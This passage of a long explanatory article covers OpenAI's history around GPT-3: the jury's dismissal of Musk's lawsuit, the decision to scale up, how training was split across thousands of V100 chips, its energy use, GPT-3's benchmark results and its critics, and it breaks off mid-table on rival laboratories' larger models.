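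Musk said that Altman "stole a charity". His lawyers argued that after 2019 OpenAI's leaders treated the nonprofit as a "shell" and moved its staff and intellectual property into the company. They said that after a further $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, OpenAI dropped its commitments to safety and open-source software and enriched insiders. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit company himself and that his $38 million in donations had no conditions, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Altman testified that becoming a for-profit was the only way to raise enough money, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. On openness, OpenAI pointed to an email in which Sutskever told Musk that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and to Musk's reply, "Yup".

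OpenAI's own announcements give the critics some support. In March 2019 it wrote that most of its staff already worked for the new company, that it was focusing "exclusively" on new technologies, "not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only after creating safe AGI. By July it was planning to license technology well before that point. The commercial plan had changed within four months, although OpenAI had not broken the March rules, which left the nonprofit's board in charge.

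On May 18, 2026, a nine-member jury decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so the court did not settle the argument. The jurors had deliberated for less than two hours after a three-week trial. Musk had three years to bring the case, and they found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

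The jurors therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had misused a charity or broken promises to Musk. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that they also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff, as OpenAI argued in its defence.

### Who wanted GPT-3 to be so large

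With Microsoft's money and machines available, OpenAI still had to decide how much to scale up. The detailed account of that decision comes from one source, *Speedrun*, an October 2025 episode of the podcast The Last Invention. Hao was one of several guests, and a transcript has no speaker labels, so the account may be hers or someone else's.

According to the podcast, Dario Amodei, a research director who also worked on safety, proposed to OpenAI's leaders that they use 10,000 GPUs for the next model. Some colleagues doubted that it was possible. Others, whom the podcast does not name, pointed out that nobody had tried it and argued that if AI might be dangerous, OpenAI should scale up gradually. Amodei answered that OpenAI should move fast to gain a lead, then use it to work out how to make the technology safe before less careful developers caught up. Altman and Sutskever both liked the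 idea. Sutskever thought scaling might bring terrifying things as well as wondrous ones, but that they should not be afraid of it.

The podcast also exaggerates a little. One speaker says that no one had ever thought about 10,000 chips before, but Sutskever had asked for 5,000 in 2017 and said Google Brain had twenty times that number. Devoting so many to one language model was new, but even that is uncertain, because 10,000 is the size of the cluster and the podcast does not establish how many of those chips the GPT-3 run used.

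Amodei's comments elsewhere fit this story, although he was explaining his beliefs, not describing the meeting. He joined Baidu in 2014 and saw speech recognition improve smoothly as models grew. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" just after the first GPT came out, and that it was not specifically about language models. He told the investment firm a16z that GPT-2 was when he became confident that scaling would keep working. He also co-authored the scaling-law study with Kaplan. Jack Clark, a close colleague, told Big Technology (2025) that Amodei "looked at this technology and assumed it would work".

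SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to Hao's book, instead describes Altman pushing for rapid growth after arriving full-time in March 2019, while Amodei and other safety researchers complain that OpenAI is not careful enough. The two accounts are compatible if Amodei wanted to build the large model but was more cautious about releasing it. The study guide's main example is a dispute over giving outside companies access to GPT-3, which the safety team thought risky because the model could write code. Big Technology likewise lists release decisions among the things Amodei did not control before he left in December 2020 to co-found Anthropic. This explanation is only plausible, and a fuller record of the 2019 discussions could change it.

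According to Big Technology, OpenAI put Amodei in charge of GPT-3, a project that cost tens of millions of dollars, and gave him 50–60% of the company's compute. Everyone else, including the researchers working on robots and games, had to share the rest.

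## How one training run is spread across thousands of chips

Microsoft announced OpenAI's cluster at its Build developer conference in May 2020. It described a single system with 10,000 GPUs, more than 285,000 CPU cores and a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection for each GPU server. OpenAI had helped build the cluster and had exclusive use of it.

Microsoft also claimed that the machine would rank among the world's five fastest publicly disclosed supercomputers. This is hard to check because the company would not give a benchmark speed or name the chips, according to The Register's *Microsoft claims it has spun up a top-five AI supercomputer*. Industry sources later told The Register that the GPUs were Nvidia V100s, and Brown and colleagues confirm in the GPT-3 paper that they trained on V100s.

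### The jump from a thousand chips

Google's large language models of the period were trained on about a tenth as many chips as GPT-3, or fewer. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) collected the figures in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. Google measured its own models, and OpenAI told the researchers how fast a V100 ran GPT-3.

| Model | When it ran | Chips | Days | Speed per chip (teraFLOP/s) | Training compute (FLOP) |
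|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | September 2019 | 512 | 20 | 45.6 | 4.05 × 10²² |
| Meena | December 2019 | 1,024 | 30 | 42.3 | 1.12 × 10²³ |
| GShard | April 2020 | 1,024 | 3.1 | 48.0 | 1.33 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 10,000 (inferred) | 14.8 (calculated) | 24.6 | 3.14 × 10²³ |

T5 treats every language task as turning one text into another, Meena is a chatbot, and GShard is a translation model that uses only a small part of its network for each token. Other developers used even fewer chips. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 256 cores of Google's TPU v3, according to The Register. Nvidia says Microsoft trained Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter model, on 256 V100s.

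The one exception was Nvidia's training of BERT-Large, which took 53 minutes on a machine with 1,536 V100s, according to Neowin's *NVIDIA registers the world's quickest BERT training time and largest transformer-based model*. That run set a speed record, but the model was about one five-hundredth the size of GPT-3.

The chip counts make the jump look bigger than it was. Google's chips ran almost twice as fast on these models as the V100s ran on GPT-3, so 10,000 V100s did about 5.7 times as much work per second as Meena's 1,024 TPUs. Over the whole run, GPT-3 used only 2.8 times as much training compute as Meena.

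At least one computer already had more than 10,000 GPUs. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 4,608 nodes with six V100s each, or 27,648 in all, according to *Highly-scalable, physics-informed GANs for learning solutions of stochastic PDEs* (2019). Scientists were already using it for neural networks. One network, which found extreme weather in climate data and won a share of the 2018 Gordon Bell Prize, sustained 999 petaflop/s, according to *Deploying Scientific AI Networks at Petaflop Scale* (2020). GPT-3 would have reached about 246 petaflop/s on 10,000 chips.

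Summit's users had to apply for time on it and share it with others. *Exascale Deep Learning for Scientific Inverse Problems*, a 2019 study on the same machine, reports measurements taken while other people's programs were running. OpenAI, by contrast, could devote much of its cluster to one language model for weeks.

### How many of the chips GPT-3 used

There is little evidence for the figure of 10,000 chips for the GPT-3 run. Brown and colleagues write only that they trained all eight models in their paper on "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft", and they don't say how many chips they used for any of them.

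Patterson and colleagues say in an appendix that they took the number from an Nvidia press release. The release is probably *OpenAI Presents GPT-3, a 175 Billion Parameters Language Model*, which repeats the phrase "part of" and gives 10,000 only as the size of the whole machine.

The 14.8 days are a calculation from that number, not a record of how long the run lasted:

3.14 × 10²³ FLOP / (10,000 × 2.46 × 10¹³ FLOP/s) ≈ 1.28 million seconds, or 14.8 days.

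With fewer chips, the same work takes proportionally longer.

| Chips | Days |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.8 |
| 5,000 | 30 |
| 2,000 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 148 |

The bottom row, a 148-day run on 1,000 chips, is doubtful. OpenAI released the paper at the end of May 2020, 148 days after New Year's Day, and had to test GPT-3 on dozens of tasks before publishing. A run on 1,000 chips would therefore have had to begin in 2019. That is possible, but several thousand chips fit the dates better.

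However many V100s were used, they ran at about 20% of their peak speed, each doing 24.6 teraFLOP/s out of a possible 125. Google's three models in the first table reached 34% to 39% on chips with nearly the same peak speed.

### GPT-3's electricity

Patterson and colleagues did not need the number of chips, because they were estimating energy. Ten thousand chips for two weeks use about as much electricity as one thousand for twenty. At 24.6 teraFLOP/s, GPT-3 took 3.546 million chip-hours. OpenAI measured 330 watts per chip, including its share of the memory, fans, network and host processors, and put the data centre's overhead for cooling and power delivery at 10%:

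3.546 million hours × 0.33 kW × 1.10 ≈ 1,287 megawatt-hours.

At the average carbon intensity of the US grid, that energy use produces 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as three round trips by a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. Patterson and colleagues used the national average for Microsoft's data centre, so the tonnage is less certain than the energy figure. Neither figure includes failed training attempts or the manufacture of the chips.

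Anthony, Kanding and Selvan (2020) had earlier published a much lower estimate, 189 megawatt-hours, in *Carbontracker*. They had no measurements from OpenAI, so they assumed a slightly faster version of the V100 running at its full rated 130 teraFLOP/s and drawing 250 watts. The chips actually ran 5.3 times slower than assumed and drew a third more power, which accounts for nearly all of the sevenfold difference.

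Brown and colleagues argue that the energy used to train a model should also be judged against how much the model is used over its lifetime. They estimate that GPT-3 can generate 100 pages of text for about 0.4 kilowatt-hours. At that rate, training it took as much energy as generating about 320 million pages.

### Why one chip is not enough

A single V100 could not have trained GPT-3 because the model does not fit in its memory. Even if the model had fit, training would have taken about 405 years at the measured speed.

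According to *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, GPT-3's parameters alone take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each, but no single GPU at the time had more than 48 gigabytes of memory. A V100 had 16 or 32, depending on the version. Two-byte numbers are precise enough for most of the arithmetic, but using them only reduces the total to 350 gigabytes.

Training needs a good deal more. The computer has to hold a gradient for every parameter, and Adam, the optimiser that OpenAI used, keeps two running averages for each one, of its recent gradients and of their squares. A common recipe uses two bytes for the parameter and two for the gradient. It then adds four bytes for each average and another four for a more precise copy of the parameter, so that very small updates do not vanish in rounding. That makes 16 bytes:

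175 billion × 16 bytes = 2.8 terabytes.

This would fill 88 of the larger V100s, not counting the intermediate results the chips must keep for the backward pass. OpenAI may have needed less, since Brown and colleagues mention memory savings from training entirely with two-byte numbers.

### Dividing the work

If a model fits on one chip, the simplest way to use many chips is data parallelism. Every chip gets a complete copy of the model and a different share of the batch. Each chip computes gradients for its share, then the chips average their gradients over the network and all make the same update. Because the copies start out identical, they stay identical.

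The chips can average their gradients by passing pieces of them around a ring, adding as they go, and then passing the finished averages around again. Each chip sends about twice as much data as its gradients contain, however many chips are in the ring.

GPT-3 was too big for this method alone, and its batches were too small. Brown and colleagues used batches of 3.2 million tokens, or about 1,560 passages of 2,048 tokens each. With one passage per chip, most of a 10,000-chip cluster would have been idle. OpenAI therefore had to split the model too, both within each matrix multiplication and between layers.

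Engineers call a split within the multiplications tensor parallelism. In part of each layer of GPT-3, the network expands a list of 12,288 numbers to 49,152 and then shrinks it back to 12,288, using one large table of parameters for each step. Suppose eight chips share this job:

1. Each chip holds an eighth of the columns of the first table and computes 6,144 of the 49,152 numbers. It needs nothing from the other chips to do so.
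2. Each chip holds the matching eighth of the rows of the second table and multiplies them by its own 6,144 numbers. This gives it a partial total for every one of the 12,288 outputs.
3. The chips add their partial totals together, and all of them now have the full result.

The chips communicate only in the last step. Attention is also easy to divide, because GPT-3 runs 96 separate attention calculations in each layer and eight chips can take twelve each. But the chips must exchange results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, or 384 times over 96 layers, and they can't continue until each exchange finishes. So engineers usually keep this kind of split inside one server, where the links are fastest. Nvidia's NVLink could move up to 300 gigabytes a second for each V100, while the network connection in Microsoft's cluster carried 50 gigabytes a second for a whole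 server.

Splitting by layers needs much less communication. One group of chips holds the first few layers, the next group holds the next few, and so on. Each group passes its results on only once per passage in each direction, so an ordinary network can cope. This is pipeline parallelism, and like an assembly line it has idle workers at the start and end of every batch. The last group waits for the first passage to reach it, and the first group later waits for the gradients to come back. With *p* groups and *m* passages going through one at a time, the idle share is

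(*p* − 1) / (*m* + *p* − 1).

More passages per batch keep the line busy for longer, and more groups lengthen the wait.

The last technique saves memory. In ordinary data parallelism, every copy of the model stores the same optimiser data, which takes up 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter in the recipe above. Microsoft's DeepSpeed software instead assigns each copy a different slice of this data. Each chip updates only the parameters in its slice, then sends the new values to the others. With 64 copies, the 16 bytes fall to about 4.2. The software can also divide up the gradients and the parameters, though this adds traffic between chips. Microsoft said its May 2020 version could train models more than 15 times larger than the same hardware could train without DeepSpeed. Brown and colleagues describe only the splits by multiplication and by layer, so GPT-3 may not have used this method.

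OpenAI has not published its exact layout, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose each copy of GPT-3 occupies 128 V100s, in 16 servers with eight chips each. The chips in a server split every multiplication between them, and each server holds six layers. Ten thousand chips then hold 78 copies, and each copy processes 20 passages of every batch. If the run lasts 14.8 days, each update takes 13.6 seconds. Averaging the gradients across copies takes slightly less than a second of that, and the chips can do much of it while they are still computing.

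The pipeline is the main problem in this layout. With 16 groups and 20 passages, the chips would be idle 43% of the time. On 1,000 chips, there would be about eight copies with about 195 passages each, and the idle share would drop to 7%. Better schedules can reduce the idle time, but adding chips still leaves each one with less work when the batch size is fixed.

### Why adding chips stops helping

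Microsoft and Nvidia published measurements of this effect for their 530-billion-parameter model. Each copy of the model ran on 280 Nvidia A100s, the successor to the V100. Thirty-five groups of eight chips divided the layers among them, and the chips within a group shared each multiplication, according to ZDNet's *Microsoft and Nvidia create 105-layer, 530 billion parameter language model*. Microsoft's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* gives the speed for three cluster sizes, all with 1,920 passages per batch.

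| GPUs | Copies of the model | Seconds per update | Speed per GPU (teraFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,240 | 8 | 60.1 | 126 |
| 2,800 | 10 | 50.2 | 121 |
| 3,360 | 12 | 44.4 | 113 |

Using 50% more GPUs made training only 35% faster, so each GPU ran about 10% slower. If the passages went through one at a time, the idle-time formula accounts for a little over half of that slowdown. Communication between GPUs probably explains much of the rest.

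A bigger batch gives every chip more to do, but beyond a certain size, increasing the batch no longer makes the model improve faster.

The gradient from one batch estimates the gradient over all the training text, much as a poll estimates an election result. When the batch is small, the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch makes each update roughly twice as useful. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, the estimate is already accurate, and adding more passages does little to improve the update.

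Brown and colleagues estimated it during training by measuring the gradient noise scale, a method that OpenAI researchers had developed in 2018. To get the noise scale, one adds up how much each part of the gradient varies from example to example, then divides by the squared length of the average gradient. If *B* is the batch size and *B*₀ is the critical batch size, the 2018 method gives two approximate rules for reaching a given loss:

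updates needed = minimum updates × (1 + *B*₀/*B*)

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + *B*/*B*₀)

Training with a batch of exactly the critical size takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of tokens. Making the batch ten times larger cuts the number of updates by 45%, but uses five and a half times as many tokens, and so five and a half times the compute. A developer with spare chips might accept some extra compute to finish sooner, but few would accept that much.

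The critical batch size grows as the loss falls. Early in training, nearly every passage pushes the model in the same direction (towards common words, for example), so a small batch is enough. Later, the remaining improvements are subtler and differ more between passages, so a larger batch is useful. Brown and colleagues started with batches of 32,000 tokens and raised them to full size over the first 4 to 12 billion tokens. Full batches were half a million tokens for their smallest model and 3.2 million for GPT-3. GPT-3's larger batches could keep more chips busy, which helps explain why OpenAI could make good use of such a large cluster in 2020.

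### When chips fail

The chips in a training run usually have to finish each update together, so one broken chip can stop thousands of others. The standard protection is to save the whole model's state regularly. After a failure, engineers replace the broken part, load the last saved version and repeat the lost work.

Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the company trained its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Over 54 days the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for things like firmware upgrades, and it traced about 78% of the 419 unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Even so, the cluster spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times.

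Llama 3's training stopped unexpectedly every three hours, but it used so many chips that this was only one stop for every 2,100 or so days of a single chip's work. OpenAI did not publish how often GPT-3's training stopped. At Llama 3's rate, GPT-3's 148,000 chip-days would have brought about 70 stops, whether it used 1,000 chips or 10,000. Each stop would have idled ten times as many chips on the larger cluster, so a minute of downtime would have wasted ten times as much computing.

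How often to save is a trade-off. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. An old rule of thumb from computing puts the best interval at

√(2 × time to save × time between failures).

If saving the model's state takes a minute and failures come every 186 minutes on average, as they did for Llama 3, the best interval between saves is about 19 minutes. Saving and redoing lost work then together take up about 10% of the run. Faster saves and faster restarts both reduce the time lost.

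By 2025, Google had trained Gemini 2.5 across more than one data centre. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, according to the company's technical report. When part of the system failed, the rest kept training at about 97% of normal speed. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more.

### Training at this scale in 2026

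Clusters have since grown far beyond ten thousand chips, and newer hardware eases some of the communication limits. Nvidia's current systems join 72 GPUs with its fastest links, up from eight in most earlier servers, so engineers can split a multiplication across many more chips before they have to use the slower network. In the latest version, Vera Rubin NVL72, each GPU has 3.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth to the others, according to Nvidia (2026). That is twelve times the V100's figure.

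Many of the largest models also need a newer kind of split. A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, contains many small sub-networks and sends each token to only a few of them. The sub-networks sit on different chips, so in each layer that contains them, many chips exchange tokens at once. Nvidia (2026) describes arranging the work so that the chips exchange tokens while they compute. If one exchange runs late, the chips have to wait for it.

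The best public evidence on how well these methods work comes from MLPerf, benchmarks that measure how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026) gives results for the DeepSeek-V3 test, which the cloud company CoreWeave ran on clusters of three sizes.

| GPUs | Minutes | Speed-up from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | – |
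| 4,096 | 3.09 | 1.79 times |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 1.53 times |

Four times as many chips gave 2.7 times the speed, and the second doubling helped noticeably less than the first, so CoreWeave's description of this as "near-linear scaling efficiency" is generous.

Nvidia reported a better result on the same test in November, with Vera Rubin keeping more than 97% efficiency as the cluster grew from 256 to 1,024 GPUs. But that is a much smaller cluster, and adding chips reduces efficiency most in the largest clusters. Nvidia set the fastest time of that round with 10,240 GPUs of the previous generation, slightly more than Microsoft's entire 2020 cluster had.

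Both companies sell what they are measuring. Their tests also last only minutes. At Llama 3's failure rate, a run on 10,240 GPUs would stop unexpectedly about once every five hours, so these tests would almost never be interrupted.

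## What GPT-3 could do and why it persuaded people

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The name GPT-3 usually refers only to the largest. The models largely kept GPT-2's design, but in some layers each position draws only on nearby tokens instead of the whole passage. They could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,400 words.

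Most of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The raw download was 45 terabytes compressed, and its quality was poor. The team trained a simple classifier to tell curated writing from random Common Crawl pages, then kept mostly the pages that resembled the curated writing, which left 570 gigabytes. They added Wikipedia, two collections of books and an enlarged version of GPT-2's web text, and repeated the sources they considered best. Common Crawl made up 82% of the available tokens but only 60% of those used in training. Training covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text and went through Wikipedia 3.4 times.

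### Setting a task in the prompt

Suppose someone wants a program that removes stray symbols from words. In 2019 that would usually have meant collecting thousands of examples for fine-tuning. A GPT-3 user could instead type something like this:

```
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
c!o.r r/u.p!t i.o/n = corruption
o.p!p/o n.e/n!t =
```

The natural continuation is "opponent", so a model that predicts text well enough does the task by carrying on the pattern. Its parameters don't change, and the next user can give the same model a different task. This is called few-shot learning. Brown and colleagues typically put 10 to 100 examples in the prompt, and they also tested the models with one example (one-shot) and with only an instruction (zero-shot).

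GPT-3 needed far less labelled data than fine-tuned models did. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, it averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task, while a version of BERT fine-tuned on 125,000 examples averaged 69.0. The best fine-tuned system scored 89.0, so a company with plenty of labelled data still had good reason to fine-tune. GPT-3 was more useful to people with only a few dozen examples and no machine-learning team.

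### Where it did well and badly

| Test | No examples | One example | Many examples | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation about a text) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
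| QuAC (dialogue between student and teacher) | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE-h (high-school English exams) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

GPT-3's result on LAMBADA mattered because sceptics had cited the benchmark as evidence against scaling. A recent record-holding model was twice the size of an earlier one but scored only 1.5 points higher, and one group of researchers concluded that making hardware and data ever larger was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the record by 18 points.

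Much of that gain came from the prompt, though. The answer to a LAMBADA question is always the last word of a sentence, but a plain prompt doesn't indicate this, so a language model wastes probability on words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues turned the test into a fill-in-the-blank exercise and put solved examples before each question. With this prompt, even their 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 78.1%, ten points more than the previous best model, which had 17 billion parameters.

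The TriviaQA result is easier to interpret. The earlier system was fine-tuned and could search an index of 21 million documents, while GPT-3 had to answer from what was stored in its parameters. The same system easily beat GPT-3 on Natural Questions. Brown and colleagues suggest that those questions depend on very fine details from Wikipedia, which may have been more than GPT-3 could hold. Still, GPT-3 scored 14.6% without examples, much higher than GPT-2's 4.1%.

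GPT-3 was surprisingly bad at comparing two pieces of text. It was right 49.4% of the time when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, about what guessing would give. On the hardest round of ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another, it scored 40.2%. Guessing would score about 33%, and the best system scored 48.3%. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 struggled because it read text only from left to right, a disadvantage GPT had also had against BERT, but they did not train a two-directional model to check. GPT-3's poor reading-comprehension results may have a similar cause.

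### What changed with size

All eight models were trained on the same text, so the differences between them come mainly from size. In the first three columns, the models had examples in the prompt. The last column shows how accurately people could tell the model's news articles from real ones, so a lower number means more convincing articles.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Removing stray symbols | TriviaQA | People's accuracy on news articles |
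|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.1% | 7.0% | 76% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 61% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 2.2% | 26.5% | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 4.2% | 32.1% | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 11.0% | 51.6% | 60% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% | 55% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 52% |

TriviaQA scores rose steadily with model size, but models with fewer than 13 billion parameters could hardly add. Kaplan and colleagues had thought a smoothly falling loss might hide abrupt changes like this.

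GPT-3 solved 80% of three-digit additions, but only about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. To see whether it had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which also suggests it was doing some kind of calculation.

For the news test, each model read three real articles as examples, then wrote articles of about 200 words to go with 25 real headlines. Around 80 Americans per model judged which articles a machine had written. They were right 52% of the time for GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%, and 86% of the time for a deliberately bad model. The figure for GPT-3 was also 52% with articles of about 500 words. However, the readers were members of the public who were not checking facts, and GPT-3 had no information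 about the events in the headlines. The 13-billion-parameter model came close, at 55%, so this result did not require a model nearly as large as GPT-3.

### Two findings that made the case for scale

GPT-3's loss stayed near the curve from the earlier scaling laws across two more orders of magnitude of compute. Test scores improved along with the loss on most tasks, which suggested that the lower loss reflected more than better prediction of trivial quirks in the text.

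Larger models also benefited more from the examples in their prompts. With 100 examples of removing stray symbols, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 0% to 0.1%, while GPT-3's rose from 8% to 67%. On LAMBADA, the fill-in-the-blank prompt lowered the smallest model's score by 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10. If this continued, an even larger model would be easier to put to new uses as well as better at old ones, which was a much stronger argument for spending money than a few points on a benchmark.

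The pattern had exceptions. On TriviaQA, examples added 16 points for the 13-billion-parameter model but only seven for GPT-3. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending to a story, they added less than half a point to GPT-3's score. The series also had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the upper end of every trend depends on one training run.

### Test questions in the training text

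When a model is trained on a large part of the web, its training text may include the questions it is later tested on. Brown and colleagues tried to prevent this by searching GPT-3's training text for 13-word sequences that also appeared in a test and removing them along with the surrounding passage. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. They discovered the bug too late to fix it without retraining GPT-3, which would have cost too much, so they left the overlaps in and tried to measure how much they affected the results.

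For each test, they removed every question that shared a run of words with the training text and scored GPT-3 on the rest. The check flagged more than half the questions in a quarter of the tests, but most scores barely moved. On LAMBADA, it flagged 43% of the passages and the score went from 86.4% to 86.0%. Two results looked less safe:

- On PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, the score fell from 82.3% to 79.3%. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, so the removed questions may simply have been easier.
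- On the Winograd puzzles, which ask what a pronoun refers to, it fell from 88.6% to 86.2%. The training text contained 132 of the 273 puzzles.

Brown and colleagues put an asterisk on both results. They dropped several other tests, including the Children's Book Test, on which GPT-2 had done well, because nearly all their material was in the training text.

This check was more careful than most developers' checks at the time, but it works poorly when most of a test overlaps with the training data. Only 38 of QuAC's 7,353 questions remained after filtering, and GPT-3 scored ten points higher on them, which is weak evidence for or against memorisation. In QuAC and two similar tests, every match the team inspected contained the source passage but not the questions and answers. Contamination is therefore a poor explanation for GPT-3's results as a whole, though it could have raised some scores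 by a few points.

### The limits that OpenAI reported

Brown and colleagues were frank about GPT-3's faults. In long passages it repeated itself, contradicted itself and lost coherence. It had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. It was expensive to run, and its training took far more text than a person sees in a lifetime. It had also picked up prejudices from the web. It linked 83% of 388 occupations more strongly with men than with women, and used words such as "terrorism" more often about Islam than about other religions.

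"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" leaves open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompt or only recognised ones it had met in training. The answer probably varies by task. Removing stray symbols looks like something it learned from the prompt, but its ability to translate French must have come from pretraining, because a page of examples is too little to learn a language from.

Brown and colleagues also warned that scaling up pure text prediction, the strategy their paper did so much to promote, was "likely to hit limits". Their training method treats every token as equally important and gives the model no experience of the physical world. They suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning and images, and OpenAI later used the first two in InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

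### A product and a flood of demonstrations

Most people encountered GPT-3 through its output rather than the paper. On June 11, 2020, OpenAI announced an API, a service that lets other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), the service began as a free two-month trial for selected users, after which OpenAI would charge for it. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model: it needed the money, few others could afford to run such a large model, and it could cut off people who misused it.

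In July the trial users began posting what they had made. The artist Mario Klingemann gave GPT-3 a title, the name of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the word "It", and got an essay about Twitter. The web developer Sharif Shameem had it write code for web pages from descriptions such as "a button that looks like a watermelon", as *OpenAI’s GPT-3* recounts. An investor at Founders Fund used it to help write an investment memo and was "truly amazed", according to the newsletter item *Generation Text*. Another developer, Arram Sabeti, wrote that using it "feels like seeing the future", which MIT Technology Review quoted in *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*.

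People post their best results, so the demonstrations were weak evidence of how often GPT-3 worked. But they were good evidence that it could do many kinds of tasks, since nobody had trained it specifically for any of them. A contributor to *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)* called it "instantly one of the most interesting and important AI systems ever produced".

GPT-3 also attracted customers. By September 2020, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access and had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products (OpenAI, 2020). *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (OpenAI, 2021) reported the following March that more than 300 apps were using the model, which was generating 4.5 billion words a day. At that rate, it produced about as much text every seven weeks as it had been trained on. OpenAI removed the waiting list in November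 2021 (OpenAI, 2021).

### The sceptics' tests

Kevin Lacker, one of the trial users, put questions to GPT-3 in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. It was good at trivia but also answered absurd questions as if they made sense (GPT-3 Demo, *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*). When he asked which number comes before a million, it answered "nine hundred thousand and ninety-nine" (reprinted in Mind Matters, 2020).

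The best-known criticism came in August from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran their prompts. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained trousers wear a bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis (2020) concluded in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that GPT-3 had learned how words go together and nothing about the world.

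Defenders replied that a better prompt often fixed such mistakes. Marcus and Davis had tried this themselves. When they presented the juice story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly labeled the mixture safe. They objected that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the answers, but it also means that a single failed prompt does not prove GPT-3 lacks the knowledge.

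Critics had a better complaint about how Marcus and Davis chose their examples. The two had first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out those it handled well. Of the 157 that remained, they counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but said these numbers were "essentially meaningless". They also marked some answers harshly. In one story a diner with no spoon tries to drink soup with a pair of glasses, and they failed GPT-3 for having the diner borrow a neighbour's spoon. The tests show that GPT-3 could go badly wrong on simple situations, but they don't measure how often it did.

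The philosopher Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti, a technologist at IBM Italia, tested GPT-3 on mathematics, meaning and ethics, and dismissed talk of emerging general intelligence as "uninformed science fiction". *Imitating Imitation* replied that all three tests were flawed, and that the mathematics test targeted a well-known weakness.

These tests were difficult to repeat later because OpenAI kept changing the models behind the API. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) reports that a question about a meaningless correlation with Donald Trump's tweets now got the same sensible answer on every attempt, when it had once got different nonsense each time. The title hints that OpenAI corrected the answer by hand, but the company had added its newer Instruct models by then, so a better model could also explain the change.

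## How rival laboratories responded

OpenAI let customers use GPT-3 but not download it, so any laboratory that wanted such a model had to train its own. The largest companies mostly built similar but larger models. Google also tried to add parameters without adding much computation, and several groups set out to build a model like GPT-3 that outsiders could study.

### Bigger models of the same kind

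GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning it uses all of its parameters to process every token. The main dense models that followed were larger.

| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters | Tokens | Chips | Training compute (GPT-3 = 1) |
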